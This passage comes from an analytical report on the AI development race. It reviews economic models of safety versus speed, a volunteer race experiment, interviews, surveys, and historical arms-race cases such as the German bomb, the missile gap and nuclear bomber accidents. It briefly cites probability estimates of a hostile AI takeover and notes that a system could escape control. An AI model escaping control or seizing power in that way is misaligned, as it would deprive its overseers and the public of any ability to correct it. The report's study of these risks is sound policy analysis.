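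To see how enmity affects a single decision, suppose a state is deciding whether to skip a safety precaution (the numbers here are invented). If it skips the precaution, it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and its AI is 70 percent safe. If it takes the precaution, its chance of winning falls to 60 percent, but its AI is 90 percent safe. The rival's AI is 70 percent safe either way.

- Skipping is worth 0.8 × 0.7 for a safe win, plus 0.2 × 0.7 × (1 − *e*) for a safe win by the rival, or 0.56 + 0.14(1 − *e*).
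- Taking the precaution is worth 0.6 × 0.9 plus 0.4 × 0.7 × (1 − *e*), or 0.54 + 0.28(1 − *e*).

Skipping the safety step benefits a government only if its enmity is above about 0.86, meaning it regards its rival's safe victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. A government with that much enmity accepts an increase in the chance of disaster from 18 to 30 percent for a tiny expected gain.

These calculations assume that the winner keeps the prize, but a winner might lose it to sabotage or to thieves who copy the model. At an enmity of 1, only a safe win that the state holds on to has any value, so each option's value must be multiplied by the chance of keeping the prize. Skipping the precaution is then no longer worthwhile once it lowers that chance by about 4 percent relative to taking it. If a winner that took the precaution would keep the prize 90 percent of the time, one that skipped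 it would have to keep the prize at least 87 percent of the time for skipping to be the better choice.

The margin is thin because the two options were nearly equal to begin with. If skipping gave an 85 percent chance of winning instead of 80, it would stop being worthwhile only once it cut the chance of keeping the prize by about 9 percent. An advocate of speed can fairly say that the more a precaution reduces the chance of winning, the stronger the justification it needs.

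The value of skipping a precaution also depends on how the rival responds. If the rival skips one too, bringing the first state's chance of winning back down to 60 percent, skipping is worth only 0.42 to the first state at an enmity of 1, which is less than it would have got if both had been careful.

### Racing at a loss

Several economists published models of the race in 2026, most of them about companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, spreading the industry's resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of "doom" if AGI arrives.

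Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe someone else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone, though it doesn't show that any particular leader is sincere.

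In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it either safer or more dangerous. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, so limits on computing power could make AGI less safe. The model also supports credible promises, because a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed gives its competitors a reason to slow down as well.

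Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but verifying the result stays expensive because it takes human time and experience. As the gap widens, companies find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, since they keep the gains while everyone shares the risk. Using AI to check AI may not help much if both have the same blind spots.

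On this account, a company has a reason to skimp on safety even without a foreign rival, so ending the race between states would not remove the problem. Catalini and colleagues treat the arms race itself as a prisoner's dilemma, in which rivalry reduces effort on alignment to a minimum, whereas Katzke and Futerman see it as a trust dilemma.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models three laboratories passing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. The risk of a catastrophe rises with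 capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept a month's delay that cut this hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for waiting longer for their profits. A racing laboratory demands 8.3 points, for three reasons:

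- It also dislikes waiting for profits, which accounts for the same 0.25 points.
- It counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two laboratories bear the rest. This adds 0.5 points.
- It wants the commercial prize for leading the market, and a head start improves its odds. This adds 7.5 points.

If a month's delay would cut the hazard by 2 points, each of the three would accept it, but only if the other two delayed as well.

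| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Even these tiny shares eventually amount to a lot of research because computing power in the model doubles every six months.

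The risk is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under a common rule. How much of that gap is due to the prize for speed depends on whether the prize is removed before or after each laboratory has to count all the danger it adds. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap. If laboratories first have to count all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33 percent with the prize still in place, and removing the prize then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The two forces multiply each other, so no single division between them is correct. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

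These sizes also depend on how Gan chose the model's inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability, and adjusted how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival until the model produced that share. The contest's large role therefore follows mostly from these assumptions. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, rivalry's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, devoting half of all computing power to capability is not an equilibrium, however strongly the contest rewards an early arrival.

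Restraint by one laboratory helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one a rule for all three would bring.

More safety research doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, while the racers raise their capability research to 75 percent of computing power. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. Jake Sullivan hoped that safety work would let the country move faster. In the model it does, but the extra speed cancels part of the added safety.

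Complete openness works as well as a common rule. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the discoveries. A government that wants a national lead would see their access as the main objection to openness, so the result is of little use to it.

### When racing persists

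Gan's laboratories choose one level of effort and keep to it, whereas real competitors watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk grows or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's.

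The result depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety.

- If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and two level firms can't sustain lasting restraint.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The intermediate case resembles the trust dilemma. In the low-danger case, both firms earn more by racing, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. But the firms count only their lost profits, and everyone else might prefer that they slow down. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, we should expect companies to race when they think AI is only slightly dangerous and to hold back when they think it is very dangerous. Much of the risk may therefore come from companies that underestimate the danger.

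Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. Suppose that the danger is constant once a firm passes the threshold, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, racing is the only one of the two outcomes possible when the disaster rate is below 0.5, and constant racing cannot be sustained above 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A disaster rate of 0.3 therefore produces a race in the first case and restraint in the second.

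In Gan's model, laboratories race harder when safety research improves. Better safety research also speeds up development in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint means going as fast as safety allows, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Unlike Gan, Fudenberg and Koh assume a threshold below which AI is perfectly safe. If no such threshold exists, firms can't avoid the danger by staying below it, and restraint is worth less.

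If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader races forever, even in the equilibrium that allows for restraint, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The hopeful results apply to an industry that is still close to the threshold, and nobody knows how to measure its distance from that threshold.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose that two companies agree to go at half speed, and that each company's newest model stays hidden for six months. A company that cheats by going at full speed gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the danger is intermediate, the companies may keep restraining themselves only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that period.

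### When watching each other helps

More information about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and reduces it in this one. This is because teams in the older model choose only once. If they learn that a rival is close, they cut corners, and nobody can respond afterwards. When competitors can keep responding, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

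Even then, faster information can backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop development permanently but find out only after a delay that their rival has stopped. In one version, each firm also fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the delay is short, each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither stops.

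Their example assumes an extreme danger, about a 63 percent chance of disaster per year if one unit of time is a year. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, endless racing is an equilibrium only when news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If each firm instead thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they might still stop together immediately when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. When the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

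The exact figures mean little outside the example, but the pattern matters for designing inspections. If the two sides barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, while a large improvement could succeed. The result also depends on stopping being permanent. If a firm could start again after finding that its rival had carried on, it would risk less by stopping first.

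### From companies to countries

Tan's *The Suicide Region* and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) both model the race as a game between the United States and China. Tan notes that the standard theory of investment predicts that decision-makers will wait when the outcome is extremely uncertain, yet both countries are speeding up while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game of preemption, in which waiting risks letting the other side move first.

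Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries, but governments could be either more or less inclined to race than companies. A company that falls behind loses profits, while a government may fear losing its independence, which gives it a stronger reason to race. But a government also answers for the lives of its citizens, so it should take far more of the harm from a disaster into account than a company does. We would need to know how hostile the two governments are to each other to tell which effect is larger, and none of these models measures that.

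They also don't measure how dangerous haste is. Gan reports estimates of catastrophe of 75 percent for a fast takeoff, 25 percent for a hostile AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates measure different risks, and none of them comes from observing how often a skipped precaution leads to a failure. Replacing the invented 70 and 90 percent safety levels in the worked example with real ones would require evidence of what particular tests found, how long the repairs took, and what would have happened without them.

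Whether the winner would keep the prize is just as uncertain. In Gan's model, laboratories keep whatever they win, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a firm that cheats keeps its lead for as long as both firms race. Neither model includes a rival that steals the winner's weights or attacks its data centres. If theft is likely, winning is worth less, so laboratories have less reason to hurry. The effect of a threatened attack is harder to judge, since a leader might respond by slowing down or by rushing to finish before the attack comes.

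## What experiments, interviews and surveys show

In models of the race, competitors work out their best choice and make it. To see what people really do, researchers have run small artificial races with volunteers. Others have asked officials, experts and the public what they think of the real race.

### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Their average age was 28, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

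Players were paired at random and told to act as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

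A winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Only winners could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the other player.

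The table shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on, and how many points each player could expect under the rules if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the 10 percent version, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so players have little reason to be careful. In the other versions, recklessness greatly reduces what players can expect to earn, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. A winner in the 90 percent version who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

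The rules help explain this. Suppose a race in the 90 percent version lasts nine rounds. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other never does, the first can expect about 99 points and the second about 9. If the second player also chooses Unsafe once, they tie and each can expect 54. As in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a tiny lead decides the race, so a small risk can be worth taking and a rival's risk is worth matching.

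### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

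Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 percent version. (A caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this difference.) But Fernández Domingos and Han added that version later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

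They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 70 percent. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs of players. In a model that allows for such differences, the link shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

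The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. It holds most clearly after a round in which both players chose Safe, when being one step behind raises a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being a step behind is instead estimated to lower a 50 percent chance to about 45 percent. In a simpler analysis where position has the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

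According to Fernández Domingos and Han, earlier contest experiments found that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. These findings give the idea some independent support, so it would be wrong to dismiss the effect, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The rules also gave losing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with almost no chance of winning could collect the higher payments for Unsafe at almost no risk. In real AI development, a laggard might well face a serious risk, because its system could escape control even if a rival had a better one.

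### A leader with a close rival

The experiment suggests one way a close rival could make a leader less safe. Suppose the leader is one step ahead and both players have been choosing Safe. If the other player switches to Unsafe, it draws level in two rounds and takes the lead in the third. A leader that sees this happening is likely to switch too, even if it would have been content to stay safe as long as the other player did.

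The evidence that the leader copies an Unsafe choice is better than the evidence for the laggard's part in this sequence. If the sequence is common, a country a few months ahead can't count on its lead to keep it careful. It would need a lead that a reckless rival couldn't quickly erase, or a way to keep the rival from becoming reckless.

However, players could get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent, so every leader had already taken more risks. Advocates of American primacy have in mind a lead that comes from more chips, better researchers or an earlier start, and no player in the game had that kind of lead. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would better test how such a leader behaves.

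Every player also had a rival, so the results don't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but the paper openly reports the predictions that failed.

A game with a £2 prize can still test an argument about incentives. If players had ignored their rivals' choices, that would have counted against the theory that recklessness spreads. But the game can't show how much risk a government would accept, because a player loses a few pounds at most and has no citizens to protect. The players also couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or hide what they were doing.

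### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises allow for more of these possibilities. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Participants play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Players can face conflicts between a company and its government, which a game with two identical competitors leaves out.

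RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of crisis exercises for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an emergency that is also a sign of where AI is heading. In the scenario it covers, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion effort to achieve AGI within twelve months. At the same time, according to Rich Girven's account of the exercises, an American company claims that it already has AGI.

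Girven values the exercises as evidence of how people reason and hesitate when technology moves faster than they can understand it. The online experiment couldn't capture this, since its players knew all the rules. But the scenario assumes an answer to one of the main disputes about racing. The organisers tell participants that China is racing, whereas the real evidence is mixed. Participants' decisions may be a good guide to how officials would react to such an announcement from China, but they are little help in judging whether one is likely. Running the same crisis without the announcement would show how much of the urgency comes from the rival.

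### What national security leaders told OpenAI

In February 2026, four OpenAI researchers published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on interviews with senior figures in national security and a few economists. The researchers thank 18 people for speaking with them, including H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser; Jack Shanahan, a retired general who has written on AI and geopolitics; the heads of RAND and the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory; and Colin Kahl, who has argued that America has no time to spare.

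The paper's main finding is that nobody interviewed was confident they could predict the future of AI or knew the best course of action. Shanahan called the problem "massive uncertainty", with officials hearing both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The paper doesn't list its questions or count the answers, so it can't show how common any view was.

Some interviewees wanted speed. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, said that "the most important thing is to get there first". Fitch's examples were fusion power and a $500 electric car, which would let their inventor dominate the world economy. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, was more concerned with whether the armed forces could absorb AI, and compared them to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. These arguments support different policies, because getting there first requires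 better models sooner, whereas Danzig's problem would remain even if America had the best models.

OpenAI has an interest in the results of these conversations. It sells the technology, it has cited competition with China when asking for lighter regulation, and its researchers chose which remarks to print. One of the 18 was OpenAI's chief economist. The paper also concludes that governments need more technical help from AI companies. Still, its central theme is uncertainty, an unlikely choice for a company that only wanted to promote a race.

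That uncertainty is a problem for arguments that assume governments expect superintelligence to be decisive, such as Katzke and Futerman's argument and the case for deterrence by sabotage. Officials who don't know whether a small lead could suddenly become decisive may do nothing for a long time and then panic. Pruet and colleagues worry that such inaction has created "a period of false stability".

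### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from around the world, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states in a race move so fast that they become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity score was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest with AI that has dangerous capabilities. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

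A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy on a huge scale, so the 16.6 percent is not an estimate of the chance that a race ends in loss of control. The figure is an average of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating such figures as real-world frequencies.

The experts' answers about remedies may be more useful. Saeri and colleagues also asked them to imagine that governments and companies had adopted pragmatic measures against each risk. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. These included extreme concentration of power but not competitive dynamics, which stayed above 5 percent. The experts thus seem to think ordinary policy could do a good deal about racing but less about what a winner might do with its power.

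The panel is not independent of the other research. Han co-wrote the study, and many of its authors also served as experts. OpenAI's interviewees included Neil Thompson, who helped conceive the study. The definition of competitive dynamics also assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts rated how bad that would be, so their ratings aren't evidence that it happens.

### What the American public wants

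In a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI is developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

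Other polls found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. The polls differ more on the gap between the parties. In a YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, only five points fewer than Democrats. The gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points. President Trump had by then opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the pollsters worded their questions differently, so the gap may not have grown as much as it appears.

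Someone can want AI to develop more slowly without wanting America to slow down while China carries on. AP-NORC came closest to asking about this when it asked which aims the government should treat as important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. These answers suggest that a government pursuing primacy above all else would rank its priorities differently from the public. They don't show how much of a lead people would give up for more safety, because respondents could call both aims important.

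### Beliefs and behaviour

Most American adults tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Most choices in the experiment were Unsafe, but its participants came mainly from outside the United States, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The closest comparison within the same people uses a gamble that players chose minutes before the race. It measured their attitude to risk with real money, but didn't predict how they raced. An official's general caution may likewise be a poor guide to what they would do after seeing a rival cut corners.

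The poll and the game also measured different things. A respondent who says AI is developing too fast is judging the pace of the whole field, but a player could change only one company's pace. Someone could sincerely want both companies to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, like the laboratories in Gan's model.

Fernández Domingos and Han would like future experiments to include monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns. Offering each pair an enforceable agreement to choose Safe would show whether people who race when acting alone would stop if they could stop together. In the 60 and 90 percent versions, a pair that signed would earn far more on average than a pair that always chose Unsafe. In the 10 percent version, each player who signed would earn about two points less, so a pair that thought only of its earnings would reject the agreement.

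## What past arms races show

The officials who ran the twentieth century's arms races had far more at stake than volunteers in an online game, and enough of their papers are now public to compare what they believed about their rivals with the truth. The United States raced against a German bomb project that hardly existed and a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. But it also signed a treaty against biological weapons that the Soviet Union broke on an enormous scale, so rivals are not always less dangerous than they look.

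### The German bomb

Fear of Hitler started the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before any American bomb would be ready.

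Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists had seen the same possibilities, which they had. But they had judged that a bomb would take an immense effort, beyond Germany's resources, and they thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The Germans stopped treating the bomb as a priority at about the time the Americans moved from research to production. Each side had assumed that the other would reach the same conclusion it had.

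By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. Its officers could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, all too easily, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but wrote that he could not "afford to accept it as a final conclusion". That November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from documents, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have had some doubt until the spring of 1945.

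Groves had a point, since failing to find a secret project doesn't prove there isn't one. But Wellerstein observes that even a remote possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

By then the project, which was meant to deter Hitler, also had other purposes. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. Arjun Makhijani found that senior officials had talked only vaguely about using the bomb on Germany, but had discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk as a specific target. The bomb was now intended for use against Japan, which did not have one.

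The physicist Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, because the German threat had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that when he asked others why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, although Rotblat published this four decades later.

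The Americans may have been right to hurry in 1942, since a slower project could have been a catastrophe if Germany had committed to building a bomb. It is more worrying that the work continued after 1943, when the reason for the race faded. A Manhattan Project for AGI, like the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024, would also acquire a staff, a budget and new reasons to exist, so it might continue even if the US discovered that China wasn't racing.

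### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and many Americans came to believe that a "missile gap" favoured the Soviets.

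The table compares American estimates of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch. The 1960 forecasts come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The last row uses a later American estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, that was based on much better evidence.

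| | Mid-1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later evidence | about 4, plus the test range | 105–120 |

The missile that caused the alarm was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union put it on only four launchers outside its test range, so the CIA and Air Force estimates for 1961 were dozens of times too high. The analysts had lacked evidence rather than skill, since the joint forecast they made in September 1961 for mid-1963 was about right.

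In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird also blame Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts and self-interest. The worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to get money to counter the threat. But both Birds are former CIA analysts, and the CIA's own forecast wasn't much better. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, and gives more weight to the shock of real Soviet achievements.

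According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, America in fact led in missiles. In their September 1961 estimate, analysts expected Soviet plans to depend increasingly on what America built, including its hardened missile silos. If they were right, the missiles America built to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own.

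A defender of those programmes could say that building too many missiles cost money, while building too few might have invited an attack. This is a reasonable argument for overestimating a rival whose strength is uncertain, provided the extra weapons are safe to own.

Better evidence ended the scare. President Dwight Eisenhower had stopped flights by U-2 spy planes for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviets complained and partly because he hoped for arms control. In August 1960 the first fully successful spy satellite in the Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Analysts needed that coverage because they could rule out hundreds of undiscovered missile sites only with pictures of nearly every possible site.

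### Bombers always in the air

From 1958 the Strategic Air Command kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack on its airfields couldn't destroy them all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) counts more than 6,000 such flights by early 1961. At times 12 armed bombers were aloft at once, and during the Cuban missile crisis the command flew up to 75 nuclear missions a day. The logic was sound, because an enemy that can't destroy the bombers on the ground has less reason to strike first.

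At the same time, engineers were introducing "sealed-pit" bombs, which always held the nuclear material and the explosives together. Crews had kept the two apart in earlier bombs until they needed the weapon. The new bombs were ready sooner, but a crash could scatter plutonium. An officer assured Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) contrasts this with a 1959 study from the Sandia weapons laboratory, which called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the bombs had to be ready for use.

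In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The crew had left both in the "safe" position, but the break-up pulled out safety pins and began the arming sequence, which normally requires a person. A switch stopped one bomb from exploding. The impact turned the other bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts.

Five years later, on January 17, 1966, another B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling over Spain. Three of its four hydrogen bombs fell around the village of Palomares, and plutonium escaped from the damaged ones. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. The fourth bomb fell into the sea, where more than 30 ships took 11 weeks to find and raise it.

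On January 21, 1968, extra seat cushions too close to a heat source started a fire on a B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew survived, but the plane crashed and all four of its nuclear bombs broke up on the ice, scattering plutonium. The United States removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water, and had to explain itself to Denmark, which governed Greenland and didn't allow nuclear weapons there. The Sandia study had pointed out that people might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war, and Thule was an especially dangerous place for an accident because it had a radar that would give warning of a Soviet missile attack.

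The Air Force ended the flights the next day. Sandia had also warned that an accident could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The loss of readiness was smaller than it might have been because the command had already cut the alert to four aircraft by 1966. By then it had more missiles on the ground and better warning.

Locks on nuclear weapons came from a different worry. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make what one document called "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in the June 1962 White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, years before Palomares. The order covered weapons in NATO commands, not the bombs on B-52s. Officials extended the idea to Minuteman missiles in 1963 and discussed other weapons in 1964, according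 to papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

In practice the locks came close to increasing both safety and readiness, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said no single device could do. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to fit locks, so the locks let the armed forces station weapons where he would otherwise not have allowed them. Jake Sullivan claims that safety lets a country move faster, and the locks support this better than his own example of the railways. But they had this effect only because Kennedy was willing to delay deployment, and a president who put primacy above all else would not have been.

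Protection against accidents took much longer. After a review in the late 1960s, officials set a limit of one chance in a million per year of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the arsenal. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't calculate the risk in some kinds of accident, so nobody had been in a position to tell Eisenhower that it approached zero. The engineers also named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern in the mid-1980s.

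### Technology roulette

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary and one of OpenAI's interviewees, draws on nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks to make a general argument that "superiority is not synonymous with security". He accepts that the American military has strong reasons to seek technological superiority. Superior weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but they can't deter accidents, because accidents aren't deliberate.

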